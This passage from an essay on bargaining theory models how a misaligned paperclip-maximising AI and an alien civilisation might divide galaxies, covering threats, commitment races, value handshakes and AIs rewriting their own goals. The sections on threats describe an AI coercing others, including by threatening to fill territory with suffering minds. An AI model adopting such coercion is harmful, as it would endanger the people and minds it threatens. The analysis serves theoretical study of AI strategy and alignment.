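| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 61.5% |
| 60% | 58% | 55% | 51% | 69.5% |
| 75% | 70% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 70% | 54% | 88.7% |

At 20% destruction, each extra percentage point in the AI's odds of winning gains it 0.8 points of territory, compared with only 0.1 at 90% destruction. If a war would destroy everything, the odds don't affect the division, and two sides with linear goals split the territory equally. Aliens with the square-root goal would get only a third, because Nash's rule gives less to a side with diminishing returns even when both fallbacks are zero.

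Patience affects only the surplus, so in a standoff it can move the AI's share only between 57% and 62%. When offers follow each other quickly, the sides divide the surplus in inverse proportion to their discount rates, the rates at which they devalue later gains. An AI with half the aliens' rate gets two-thirds of the surplus, bringing its total share to 60.3%. With a tenth of their rate, its total share is 61.5%. A paperclip maximiser that doesn't care when it makes its paperclips might therefore have a small advantage over aliens who want to enjoy their galaxies soon.

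The advantage could be much larger if delay took a fixed amount from each side instead of a fraction of its gain. Binmore and colleagues report in their survey that whichever side loses less from delay then gets all or nearly all of the surplus, however small the difference. If the AI had to use more resources than the aliens each year to guard the border, because it had more territory to protect, the aliens could win almost everything in dispute.

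A risk of accidental war reduces the more patient side's advantage. If talks have a constant chance λ per year of ending in such a war, each side's weight in dividing the surplus is proportional to 1/(λ + ρ), where ρ is its discount rate. Suppose the AI's discount rate is 1 in a billion per year and the aliens' is 2 in a billion. With no risk of accident, the AI gets two-thirds of the surplus. With a risk of 10 in a billion per year, it gets about 52%. The risk also moves the relevant fallback from the standoff towards the war. For powers that plan over billions of years, even a tiny chance of an accident at the frontier could matter more than the difference in their patience.

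## Whether threats and advance commitments change the shares

So far, each side's fallback has been whatever it would do anyway if talks failed. But a side can also choose its fallback to frighten the other into conceding more. Nash extended his theory to cover such threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In the extended version, each side first names what it will do if talks fail, and cannot back out later. The two sides then bargain by Nash's earlier rule, with the results of carrying out these threats as their fallbacks.

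If both sides have linear goals, and a₀ and b₀ are fractions of the whole territory, the AI gets

x = (1 + a₀ − b₀)/2.

The fallbacks affect the shares only through the difference between them, so each side gains from any threat that would hurt the other more than itself.

### What a threat is worth

If the alternative to a deal is war, the AI's fallback is 48% and the aliens' is 32%, and the AI gets 58% in the deal. Suppose the AI sets up its defences so that, if it loses the war, they destroy half of what the aliens would otherwise be left with. The AI loses nothing by this, because the destruction happens only after it has already lost everything. The aliens' fallback drops to 16%, and the split moves from 58/42 to 66/34. If the aliens concede, the AI never has to carry out the threat.

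The aliens can prepare the same threat. If each side would ruin half of the other's winnings, the AI's fallback is 24% and the aliens' is 16%, and the AI gets only 54%. A threat that both sides can make favours the weaker side, as a more destructive war does.

The same is true of threatening war when the alternative is a standoff. In a war, the AI would lose 9 of the 57 galaxies it could keep in the standoff, and the aliens would lose 6 of their 38. Binding itself to attack if talks failed would therefore reduce the AI's share, but the same commitment by the aliens would raise theirs from 40.5% to 42%. The aliens' threat would not be credible without a binding commitment, because they too prefer the standoff to war.

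A commenter on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a forum post about cooperation between AIs, argued that rational AIs would take destructive power into account when setting the terms of a deal. If a paperclip maximiser had a button that could destroy half of the other side's utility, the two could merge into one AI that gave more weight to paperclips. The commenter also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that if a war to shut down the paperclip maximiser would destroy X resources, it is better to merge with it and use X/2 for paperclips. Nash's formula gives the same result, since fallbacks of 0 for the paperclip maximiser and 1 − X for its opponent give the maximiser a share of X/2.

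Another participant objected that this would reward the paperclip maximiser for becoming harder to destroy, and so lead to an arms race. The reply was that nobody needs to build the weapons, because the bargain can take into account the resources an arms race would have used up. That might work for AIs that meet before they have armed. In the running example, the AI and the aliens have each been expanding for more than 500 million years when they meet, so they have had plenty of time to build weapons to use in negotiations.

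The AI and the aliens could both end up worse off if each can build a system for ruining the other's winnings. Suppose that building one uses up 5 galaxies. Having one gains the AI 8 galaxies from the aliens, or the aliens 12 from the AI, whatever the other side does, so both build one. The AI ends up with 49 galaxies and the aliens with 41. If neither had built one, they would have had 58 and 42.

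*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, criticises a bargaining rule called the CoCo value for rewarding threats. If you don't care whether you take some action, and your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the rule lets you demand $500. Everyone then has a reason to invent worse ways of hurting others, even if nobody intends to use them.

### Refusing to give in

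Soares argues the opposite, that a well-designed agent does not give in to threats, because giving in would lead others to threaten it. Anyone considering a threat has to predict the target's response, and there is no point in threatening a target that will refuse. He was discussing a plan for humans to threaten a misaligned AI, but the argument would apply equally to aliens threatened by an AI.

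An opponent might be stubborn enough to carry out a threat even when it knew doing so would achieve nothing. Soares thinks the target should still refuse, because if stubbornness worked, other agents would make themselves stubborn and hide the evidence that they had done it on purpose. He allows that yielding could make sense if it would not encourage anyone else the target might ever meet to become stubborn, but he doubts the real world is like that. He presents this view as a strong guess, not a proof.

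Whether refusal is wise depends on how often it prevents the threat. If the aliens yield when the AI threatens to ruin half of what they win, they get 34 galaxies. If their policy is to refuse, and the AI foresees this and makes no threat, they get 42. But if the AI has already committed to the threat, refusing leaves them with only 16. Refusing is therefore the better policy if it has more than about a 69% chance of preventing the threat. The case for refusing is stronger if the aliens have other dangerous neighbours, who would learn from any concession that threats work.

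The AI would have to predict the aliens' policy without hearing about it from them. In the running example, it expands for about 600 million years before it first sees the aliens leave home, and it may have settled its own policy long before then. Soares's argument works best between agents that can work out each other's reasoning from general principles, and it is unclear how well a superintelligence could do this for a species it had never observed.

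### Telling a threat from a fallback

A side that refuses threats needs a way to recognise them. Diffractor suggests asking whether the other side's fallback is its best response if negotiations break down, or whether it chose that fallback only because its opponent hates it. If talks failed, a side that had made such a threat would wish it had prepared something else.

Diffractor proposes accepting a pair of plans as the fallback only if neither side would want to change its plan, given the other's. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium, though Diffractor prefers a broader version in which the sides can coordinate using a shared source of randomness. The standoff passes this test as long as both sides would rather guard the border than attack. But many pairs usually pass, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose between them.

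The AI's plan to ruin what the aliens win is harder to classify. The AI would carry it out only once the war was lost, when it would have no reason either to do so or to refrain. But it might also do much the same thing without intending a threat, since a retreating paperclip maximiser would want to turn as many stars as possible into paperclips before the aliens captured them. The aliens could refuse to make concessions in response to a threat to burn galaxies and then lose just as much to the AI's ordinary conduct in war.

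A commenter on Diffractor's post objected that an agent can choose its policy as well as its actions. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, an agent might sincerely commit to driving straight on because that policy gets it the best result. The commenter also pointed out that if only sincere fallbacks count, agents have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. An AI could make itself enjoy burning alien worlds, and its plan to burn them would then be sincere. The commenter did not think this second objection was very strong, since the scheme probably gives agents reasons to misreport their preferences anyway.

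The same commenter suggested using whatever really happens when bargaining fails, but admitted that it is hard to know the outcome of a conflict that everyone avoided.

### The ROSE value

In September 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value ("Random-Order Surplus Extraction"), a rule designed to resist threats. It is calculated as if chance decided which side moves first. The first mover expects the other side to respond in its own best interest, and offers it just enough to cooperate instead. The second mover accepts and keeps any remaining gains. Each side's ROSE value is the average of what it would get by moving first and by moving second.

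In a simplified version of the standoff, the aliens can secure 38 galaxies by themselves and the AI can secure 57. If the AI moves first, it leaves the aliens 38 and takes 62. If the aliens move first, they leave the AI 57. The AI's average over the two cases is 59.5, the same as under Nash's rule.

The AI might have a weapon that ruins 16 alien galaxies whatever the aliens do. If the AI moves first and uses the weapon, the total falls from 100 to 84, and the amount the aliens can secure falls from 38 to 22. The difference is still 62, so the AI gains nothing by using it.

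If the weapon fires only when the aliens refuse to cooperate, the total stays at 100, so the AI can take 78 when it moves first. Its average rises to 67.5, the same as under Nash's 1953 rule. Most serious threats are conditional like this, so the ROSE value gives less protection than its design suggests.

However terrible its threat, the AI can take at most all 100 galaxies when it moves first. If the aliens can still hold it to 57 when they move first, its average over the two cases cannot exceed 78.5. If both sides could make unlimited conditional threats, each would average 50.

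Diffractor acknowledged that the rule is not threat-proof, and later reported finding another that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats but still needs a lot of work. Even if that work succeeds, an AI with an effective threat has no reason to accept a rule that makes its threat worthless, unless it expects the aliens to refuse anything else.

### Commitment races

If refusing works only when the other side knows about it in time, both sides will want to commit early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger of such a race for agents that care only about the future consequences of their actions. These agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to yield without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats when they have little reputation to protect. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns that the other has.

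Suppose that before contact, the AI can bind itself to fight unless it gets 66 galaxies, and the aliens can bind themselves to fight unless they get 50. The table shows how many galaxies each side can expect, with the AI's number first.

| | Aliens stay flexible | Aliens commit to 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI stays flexible** | 58 / 42 | 50 / 50 |
| **AI commits to 66** | 66 / 34 | 48 / 32 (war) |

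By committing, the AI gains 8 galaxies if the aliens have stayed flexible and loses 2 if they have committed too. It should therefore commit unless it thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the aliens have done so. The aliens face the same possible gains and losses. If each side thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has committed, both commit and they go to war.

Kokotajlo explains that the outcome of such a race depends on what each side has learned about the other when it commits, not on who commits first by the clock. Two powers a billion light-years apart can each commit millions of years before the news could reach the other. They could avoid a collision only if at least one of them predicted what the other would do.

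Even two sides that only want to be fair could end up at war. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each modify themselves to punish bullying. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution gives as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. If the AI's utility is linear in territory and the aliens' utility is the square root of theirs, as in the earlier example, the two solutions differ by only about a quarter of a percent of the territory, and war would destroy about 80 times that much.

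Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence may not foresee this problem in time, because the pressure to commit early may lead an AI to do so while it is still young and less wise than it will become. An AI can also make lasting commitments more easily than a human can, by changing its own code. He is not certain that the problem is serious, but he worries that even a well-aligned AI could end up fighting many other value systems, an outcome he says would make us wish we had built a paperclip maximizer instead.

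Yudkowsky has suggested a softer kind of commitment that makes small disagreements less dangerous. An agent that receives an offer it considers unfair accepts it with a probability just low enough that the other side expects no more from it than from a fair offer. If the aliens think 58/42 is fair and the AI insists on the existing 60/40 border, they accept with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The AI then expects no more than 58 galaxies, and the aliens still expect nearly 39, compared with 32 if they always refused. This still leaves about a one-in-six chance of war over two galaxies, so it is a poor substitute for agreeing on what is fair.

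### A pledge to fight misaligned AIs

MSRayne's proposal in *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* would use an advance commitment to help the victims of a misaligned AI. Humanity would send other civilisations everything it knows about alignment, with as little as possible that would help them build more powerful AI. The message would also contain a pledge about how humanity's own aligned superintelligence would treat any other superintelligence it met:

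- If the other is not aligned with its makers, humanity's will act against it.
- If the other is aligned, but its makers knew about the pledge and did not adopt it, humanity's will still act against it, though perhaps less harshly.
- If the other is aligned and its makers adopted the same pledge, humanity's will cooperate and share the universe with it.

Acting against another superintelligence would mean war, or producing large amounts of whatever it most dislikes. The hope is that a misaligned AI expecting such opponents would change its goals in advance to become at least partly aligned with its makers. MSRayne asks it to adopt its makers' values, not humanity's, because an AI so far away would not know what humans value and its makers would resent the demand. In return for joining the pledge, humanity would be protected if its own AI turned out to be misaligned. The pledge also punishes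 civilisations that don't join, because they would benefit from this protection without helping to provide it.

With linear goals on both sides, the AI might give up a lot. If it could expect 58 galaxies from an ordinary treaty but only 48 from a war with aliens who had taken the pledge, it would devote up to 10 of its 58 to its makers' values if that secured the treaty. With only an even chance of meeting such aliens, it would give up at most 5. It might also wait until it saw the aliens coming, by which time its makers could be long dead.

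The pledge is itself a threat. The aliens would get 42 galaxies from the treaty and 32 from war, so they would fight only to influence how AIs behave. By Soares's argument, the AI should ignore it. The pledge would not be a threat if the aliens hated the AI's use of its territory enough to prefer war, and MSRayne calls the existence of misaligned AIs abhorrent. But war would reduce each side's expected holdings by 10 galaxies, so the aliens would prefer it only if they minded each galaxy of paperclips more than they valued a galaxy of their own.

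MSRayne answers the objection that war would waste resources by saying that the waste is the point, because it gives the AI a reason to change. That answer is good only if nearly every AI changes. Suppose a galaxy devoted to another species' values is worth a tenth as much to the aliens as one of their own. If the AI gives up 10 galaxies, the aliens gain the equivalent of one of their own, but if it refuses, they lose 10 by going to war. The pledge is worth making only if more than about 91% of AIs comply.

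The pledge looks better to a civilisation that does not yet know whether its own AI will be aligned, because it then works like insurance. A civilisation whose AI turns out well no longer needs that protection but still has to keep the pledge. The AI's makers would have to build the pledge into it beforehand, and a commenter pointed out that they might not know how. MSRayne conceded that a reasonable attempt should be enough.

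The same commenter called the pledge a hawkish strategy that works only if the other side backs down, and noted that humanity would announce it while still small and weak. MSRayne accepted that a paperclip maximiser might already be expanding towards Earth, and that the message could ruin any chance of a compromise with it.

The message would also be very hard to deliver. MSRayne estimates that aliens could read Earth's radio signals from no more than a few hundred light-years away. The post also suggests using a huge mirror to make the Sun appear to flash, or bacteria carrying the message in their DNA, but MSRayne admits that the task may require an aligned superintelligence. Even a signal that could cross a billion light-years would arrive only 250 million years before probes launched at the same time at 0.8 of light speed. The signal would help only a species that could understand it but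 had not yet built its AI. MSRayne suggests that even without a message, humanity's pledge would be some evidence that other civilisations had thought of the same idea. After reading criticism of the proposal, MSRayne called it "a really horrible idea".

### Threats of suffering

If the aliens threatened the AI, it could threaten them in return, and it might have much more to threaten them with. For a paperclip maximiser that counts only existing paperclips, the worst outcome is a universe with none, which gives it zero utility. Aliens who care about the welfare of minds could face something far worse than owning no galaxies, because the AI could fill its territory with minds and make them suffer. It would have a reason to do so if it expected to get more paperclips as a result, even if it weren't cruel.

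In Nash's formula, the aliens' fallback can then be negative. Suppose that filling one galaxy with suffering would be as bad for the aliens as losing ten of their own. For each galaxy the AI committed to using this way if talks failed, its own fallback would fall by 1 and the aliens' by 10, so its share under the treaty would rise by 4.5 galaxies. Starting from a share of 58, it would need to commit only about nine galaxies to get everything. The aliens would accept because they would rather have nothing than allow so much suffering.

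The most destructive threat the aliens could make in reply would be to leave the AI with no paperclips. This would help the aliens, but the rule would still give the AI everything once its own threat was as bad for the aliens as owning all 100 galaxies would be good.

A policy of refusal might prevent the threat, but it is riskier here than with other threats. If yielding means losing everything and refusing could lead to an outcome as bad as losing 1,000 galaxies, the aliens should refuse only if the policy has at least a 96% chance of stopping the AI from making the threat. They might still refuse on principle, or because other neighbours would copy a successful threat. The side that cares more about others is easier to exploit unless it has a reliable reputation for refusing.

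The asymmetry depends on what each side values. An AI that wants to keep some number in its memory high might fear a future in which the aliens ran many copies of it and kept the number low. Aliens who had no feelings and didn't care about those of others would be immune to threats of suffering, and Soares guesses that many advanced species are not sentient. Aliens whose compassion extends to strangers are the most exposed to such threats, and also the most likely to help the survivors of an AI takeover.

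## Merging the two goals instead of dividing space

A border lets each side use its own region as it likes. In a value handshake, the two sides instead pool everything they have and give it to a single AI with a compromise goal. Alexander, in the passage quoted on *Value handshakes*, gives two reasons to prefer this to a treaty. The merged AI could use each resource for whatever it suits best without trading, and it would present a united front to any third party. Whether those advantages appear depends on the compromise goal, and the simplest version of that goal can leave one side with nothing.

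### How a value handshake would work

The two sides would go through four steps:

1. Each side estimates its fallback, as it would for any treaty.
2. They agree on an outcome that both prefer to their fallbacks, for example by Nash's rule.
3. They look for a weight w, between 0 and 1, that makes this outcome the one with the highest value of U(o) = w × a(o) + (1 − w) × b(o).
4. They turn all their resources over to an AI that maximises U, either by rewriting their own goals or by building a successor together.

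Alexander's version skips the second and third steps and takes the weights straight from each side's chance of winning a war.

The reason for adding the two utilities together is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, uses a version of it to work out how agents who can never meet should compromise. Suppose that each side ranks gambles by their expected utility, and that the merged AI does so too. Suppose also that whenever both sides like one gamble at least as much as another, the merged AI agrees. Its utility function must then be equivalent to a weighted sum of theirs. (Harsanyi's original proof contained an error, but others have since published correct ones.)

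The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that any other way of combining goals can lead an AI to choose something that is worse for everyone. Suppose the two parents want a mixture of 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks, so they tell the merged AI to maximise

P^0.6 × T^0.4,

where P and T are the numbers of galaxies it uses for each. With 100 galaxies, it will choose 60 and 40, as they hoped. Now suppose it discovers that the territory would yield 5% more if all of it served one purpose. A lottery with a 60% chance of all paperclips and a 40% chance of all thumbtacks would then be worth 63 galaxies of paperclips and 42 of thumbtacks in expectation. Both parents have linear goals, so both would prefer the lottery. The merged AI refuses it, because a world without paperclips scores zero and so does a world without thumbtacks.

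The theorem does not determine the weights, and even allows a weight of zero for one side. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, makes the same point about efficiency in a model of two parties who build a machine to act for both. A machine that served only the first party would be efficient, but the second party would not agree to build it.

### How a weighted sum can give one side everything

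Suppose that the AI and the aliens both have linear goals and need the same matter. If a fraction x of the galaxies serves the AI's goal, the AI's utility is x and the aliens' is 1 − x. With Alexander's weights, the merged AI maximises

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,

which is highest when x = 1. It makes nothing but paperclips. It would do the same if the weight on paperclips were 0.51, and at 0.49 it would make none at all. At exactly 0.5, every division scores the same, so the merged AI has no reason to choose 58/42 over anything else. Alexander's mixture of 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks can't come from weighting two such goals 60/40.

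Oesterheld gives an example of this problem in which three people divide a supply of strawberry and vanilla cake. Their preferences differ, but each person's utility is linear in the amount of each flavour they get. Except in exact ties, maximising a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the strawberry to one person and all the vanilla to one person, so at least one person gets no cake, whatever the weights.

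A lottery would avoid the difficulty. Critch's machine can draw a random number at the start and use it to choose permanently which policy to follow. The AI and the aliens could give paperclips a 58% chance of getting all 100 galaxies. Two sides with linear utilities would value this exactly as much as a 58/42 border, but one of them would end up with nothing, so they may as well keep the border. Critch also suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the merged AI has a unique best division. That works too, but it produces the division the two sides had already agreed on.

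*What is a "value handshake"?*, an explanatory page for general readers, uses the term more broadly. It describes AIs with incompatible goals dividing the universe according to their strength, and says they might merge if their goals are compatible. Merging seems more sensible when goals are compatible than when they conflict.

If one side's goals saturate, a weighted sum can produce a real compromise. Suppose the aliens' utility is the square root of their share. The merged AI moves galaxies from one use to the other until a little more territory would add equally to both weighted terms, which happens when

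w = (1 − w) / (2√(1 − x)).

Under Nash's rule with war as the alternative, these aliens got 30.5% of the galaxies. Putting 1 − x = 0.305 into the equation gives weights of about 0.475 for the AI and 0.525 for the aliens. The table shows the results of other weights.

| Weight on the AI's goal | AI's share, linear aliens | AI's share, square-root aliens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 43.8% |
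| 0.475 | 0% | 69.5% |
| 0.50 | any division | 75% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 88.9% |

Alexander's 60/40 weights also fail here, because they leave the aliens with 11.1% of the galaxies and these aliens would rather fight than accept less than 12.8%. The right weights avoid this, but they only reproduce the split a treaty would have given.

The first advantage Alexander gives for merging arises when the two sides want different materials. In the earlier example of metal-rich galaxies and galaxies of long-lived stars, a merged AI would give each kind to the side that prefers it under any weights between 0.25 and 0.75. A treaty can do this too, as long as the two kinds of galaxy are easy to tell apart and assign. A merged AI would do better if every star system contained something each side wanted, because separate owners would have to share the system or ship materials back and forth.

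### Structures that serve both goals

The best argument for merging is that some uses of matter might satisfy both sides. Forethought calls these "hybrid goods". In its example, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, and they create a shared society whose members are very blissful and very wise. Each group gets much more of what it values than it would from half the resources.

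Suppose the AI and the aliens could build a structure that gives each side 70% of the value it would get from using the same matter only for its own goals. If they filled all 100 galaxies with these structures, each side would have the equivalent of 70 galaxies. Compared with a 58/42 split, the AI would gain 12 and the aliens would gain 28. The merged AI would also no longer need finely tuned weights, because it would choose these structures everywhere under any weights between 0.3 and 0.7, including Alexander's 60/40.

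A structure that gave each side 50% would be useless. If it filled the territory, the AI would get 50, which is less than it gets from the border. Using it in only some galaxies wouldn't help either, because with linear goals both sides could get as much by dividing the same matter between them.

A structure that gives both sides the same percentage of what they would get from a galaxy of their own can help both only if that percentage is above 50, even though the AI's share is 58%. With a 55% structure, the sides could fill 87 galaxies with it and leave the other 13 for pure paperclips. The AI would then have the equivalent of about 61 galaxies and the aliens about 48, so both would do better than under a 58/42 split. If the structure gives the two sides different percentages, it can help two linear sides only if the percentages add up to more than 100.

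The sides could build such structures without merging. Each could keep its own territory and promise to fill it with them, but each would be tempted to cheat. For example, the AI might hold 58% of the space and the aliens 42%, with the structures giving each side 70% of the value it would get from using the same space only for its own goal. If both sides kept their promises, the AI would get 70 out of a possible 100. If it secretly made only paperclips on its side while the aliens kept their promise, it would get 58 + 0.7 × 42, or about 87, and the aliens would get about 29. One advantage of a joint successor is that it would have no private goal to cheat for.

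#### How likely such structures are

Forethought is pessimistic about compromise between views that are linear in resources and don't discount the future. Each such view probably has a very specific idea of the best use of matter, so a compromise between two of them is unlikely to achieve much by either standard. Forethought adds that similar views may have less to gain from compromise than very different ones. For example, two people who care about worship but follow different gods can't perform one act that serves both gods, but either person might reach a deal with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

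Alexander's two AIs fit this description well. A paperclip and a thumbtack are both small pieces of bent metal. An object that worked as both would probably take about as much metal as one of each, so his example may be close to the worst case for merging.

How well a paperclip maximiser and living aliens could merge their goals depends on what limits each of them. Aliens who mainly want bodies, buildings and soil would compete with the AI for matter, but if they mainly want energy, there may be room for both. An AI that wanted as much metal as possible might fuse the hydrogen in stars into iron, which releases slightly less than 1% of the hydrogen's mass as energy. The AI would need some of that energy to make and defend its paperclips, and the aliens could live on the rest. If their habitats and machines took up a tenth of the matter, the AI could still make about 90% as many paperclips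 as it could alone. This is speculation about engineering that nobody can do. The arrangement would also fail with an AI that wanted to run as many copies of some pointless computation as possible, because that AI would want the energy too.

Richer goals offer more ways to merge. An AI with a distorted version of its makers' values might want minds that praise it, and the aliens might want minds that lead happy lives. The same minds could do both if the praise took little of their time. But an AI that cared about every detail of those minds would be like the rival worshippers, since each detail could conflict with something the aliens wanted.

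If one side's goals saturate early, a border may already give both sides nearly everything they want. Forethought imagines a society where most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first group got the Milky Way and the second got every other reachable galaxy, each would consider the result close to the best possible future. But Forethought also suggests that as people become enormously rich, they may focus on whichever of their preferences saturate most slowly. If the same is true of the AI and the aliens, which each hold around a million galaxies, they probably value whatever they still want more of almost linearly.

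### What a single owner would save

Even without hybrid structures, a merged AI could save resources that two owners would waste. It would have no internal border to guard, which would save the 5 galaxies used for guarding in the standoff, and no rival to race for unclaimed space. One participant in the forum discussion *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* makes a similar case about the United States and China. They worry that continued rivalry in space could lead to war, threats and a wasteful scramble for resources, and would prefer a joint superintelligence in which each country had some influence.

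Ordinary economies of scale probably matter less. A factory can't serve galaxies millions of light-years away, and each side already has far more resources than any single project could use. Knowledge is an exception, because a discovery can be used across any amount of territory, but the sides could exchange discoveries by message.

Merging could save the most on defence against third parties. If the AI and the aliens would each need to use 10% of their resources to hold off another neighbour, and a joint defence would need only 6% of the total, merging would save 4 galaxies out of 100. An alliance could save as much while both sides stayed loyal, but an ally might hold back and let the other take the losses. A merged AI would have no reason to do this.

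### Units and small weights

The weights of 0.475 for the AI's goal and 0.525 for the aliens' depend on the units used to measure each goal. They assume that owning all 100 galaxies counts as 1 for each side. If the AI instead counted its galaxies and the aliens took the square root of their number, owning all 100 would be worth 100 to the AI and 10 to the aliens, and the weights for the same 69.5/30.5 division would be about 0.083 and 0.917. Until the two sides fix the units, it makes no sense for the aliens to object that 0.475 is too high because the AI is worse than they are, or for the AI to demand 0.6 because it is stronger.

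One common way to put both sides' utilities on the same scale is to set each side's worst possible outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Oesterheld rejects this for compromises because it can leave someone worse off than having no compromise. If a millionaire and a beggar gave equal weight to each other's wishes, the millionaire would spend half their fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little in return. Oesterheld would instead look for weights that give everyone the same gain from the compromise. This still involves comparing utilities, but a mistake would do less harm because everyone would gain something.

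The lack of a common unit is a serious objection to any plan that starts by choosing weights, including Alexander's. It doesn't affect the four steps above if the sides use Nash's rule, since they choose the outcome first and the weights follow from it.

A side with a small weight might gain nothing it values. Linear aliens with a weight of 0.1 would get no territory unless some use of matter was far more valuable to them than to the AI. Square-root aliens with the same weight would get about 0.3%, or some 6,700 galaxies in the running example. The merged AI would also use as few resources as possible to satisfy the aliens' part of the goal. That is harmless if their utility function captures exactly what they want. But if it specified only "as many contented minds as possible", a merged AI whose goal was mostly paperclips would give them the smallest minds that counted as contented.

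Both sides may have trouble writing down a utility function. The aliens may be billions of individuals who disagree, and an AI that learned its goals through training might have no separate part that contains those goals. The two sides could still design a successor whose values were a rough compromise, but they would lose the precision that makes the theorem useful.

### When the two sides disagree about the facts

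*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* describes Harsanyi's theorem as assuming probabilities that are objective or that everyone accepts. Critch worked out what happens when two parties who build a machine together have different beliefs and each knows what the other believes.

In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, but a robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could never match it.

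Critch proved that any efficient policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. The policy must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine later observes. The party that predicts better therefore gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its view of the facts.

Suppose the AI and the square-root aliens merge with weights of 0.475 and 0.525. The AI thinks there is an 80% chance that a distant region is empty, while the aliens put it at 40%. If the region turns out to be empty, the weights are multiplied by 0.8 and 0.4. After rescaling to add up to 1, they are about 0.64 and 0.36, and the AI's goal gets 92% of the galaxies. If the region turns out to be inhabited, the weights become about 0.23 and 0.77, and the AI's goal gets nothing.

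Both sides would gladly sign this contract. By its own estimate, the AI expects 74 galaxies instead of 69.5, and the aliens value the gamble as much as a guaranteed 50 galaxies, instead of 30.5. But they can't both be right about the odds, and an AI that lost the bet would have done better by fighting. They could limit the losses by writing a minimum share for each side into the merged goal, but each side would then expect a smaller gain.

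Two superintelligences that pooled their observations might end up with few disagreements. Critch calls it unrealistic to assume that the parties know everything about each other's beliefs when one has seen things the other hasn't. He suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for information. After hundreds of millions of years in different parts of space, the AI and the aliens would have plenty of information to trade. Critch also notes that a party might misreport its beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem to matter more to it.

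### Changing one's own goals to gain partners

An AI might alter its goals even without a formal merger. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI would do so if three things were true. It must expect the change to serve its current goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function. A paperclip maximiser might therefore come to value something besides paperclips because its old self expected to get more paperclips that way. (The orthogonality thesis is the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The authors think that an AI with powerful peers would choose goals that depended partly on its intelligence.)

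An AI with linear goals could make such a change while giving up little. Suppose it still counts 1 for each galaxy of paperclips but adds 0.9 for each galaxy that the aliens hold. It still won't give any of its own galaxies away, because it would lose 1 and gain only 0.9. But if seizing an alien galaxy would use up a fifth of a galaxy's resources in fighting, it no longer wants to, since it would gain 0.8 and lose 0.9. Linear goals switch sharply between all and nothing, which ruins a merger of such goals but is useful here. If the aliens could confirm the change, they could reduce their guards, and the AI would have given up only thefts that it might have got away with. The drawback is that anyone who threatened the aliens' galaxies could now coerce the AI as well.

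Oesterheld thinks that partial concern of this kind makes both sides miss possible gains. If a galaxy is worth 1 to the AI and 1.1 to the aliens, an AI that gives the aliens' interests 0.9 times the weight of its own will keep it, even though both sides could benefit from many such transfers in both directions. He therefore argues that everyone should adopt the same impartial weights, but he says he has no formal proof that biased weights are always inefficient.

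Miller and colleagues describe how merging goals could lead an AI to work against its original goal. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make by cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser has voluntarily changed its goals twice and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

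The alliance might go wrong even without an enemy. With equal weights on two linear goals, the allies would make only thumbtacks if a thumbtack took slightly less metal than a paperclip. Miller and colleagues propose that the paperclip maximiser should agree to the first change of goals only if it also becomes unwilling to make any later change that would be a loss by its original goal. This would block the third AI's demand, but it wouldn't stop the allies from making only thumbtacks, because that involves no further change of goals. The original contract would therefore have to guarantee a share of paperclips.

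An AI that chooses goals for their effect on others may not choose friendly ones. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies and visibly makes itself hate green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which produces the paperclips it originally wanted. Aliens who could read the AI's utility function perfectly might still not know why the AI had it.

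Miller and colleagues expect an AI to abandon nearly all of its original goal if competition is strong enough. They imagine many AIs that need the same limited resources, have the same technology, cannot agree to compete less fiercely, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each AI can gain an advantage by giving up a little more of its old goal to become a slightly more attractive ally, so the survivors end up caring about almost nothing except their influence on one another. The survivors might even converge on nearly the same utility function.

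A meeting at one border is unlikely to go that far. If defenders have the advantage, an AI that is slightly weaker than its neighbour loses little and doesn't die. The AI in the running example has also spent hundreds of millions of years expanding without any peers to influence. Miller and colleagues themselves expect only some modification when an AI faces a few powerful agents, and none when it is by far the strongest. Many hostile neighbours would give an AI more reason to change, but they would also have more reason to question whether the change was real.

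## Checking and keeping an agreement across great distances

An AI that rewrites its goals to please the aliens gains little unless they can tell that the change is real and will last. The same is true of any other promise. No court can enforce an agreement between the two sides, so a deal that both prefer to war can still fail if neither trusts the other to keep it.

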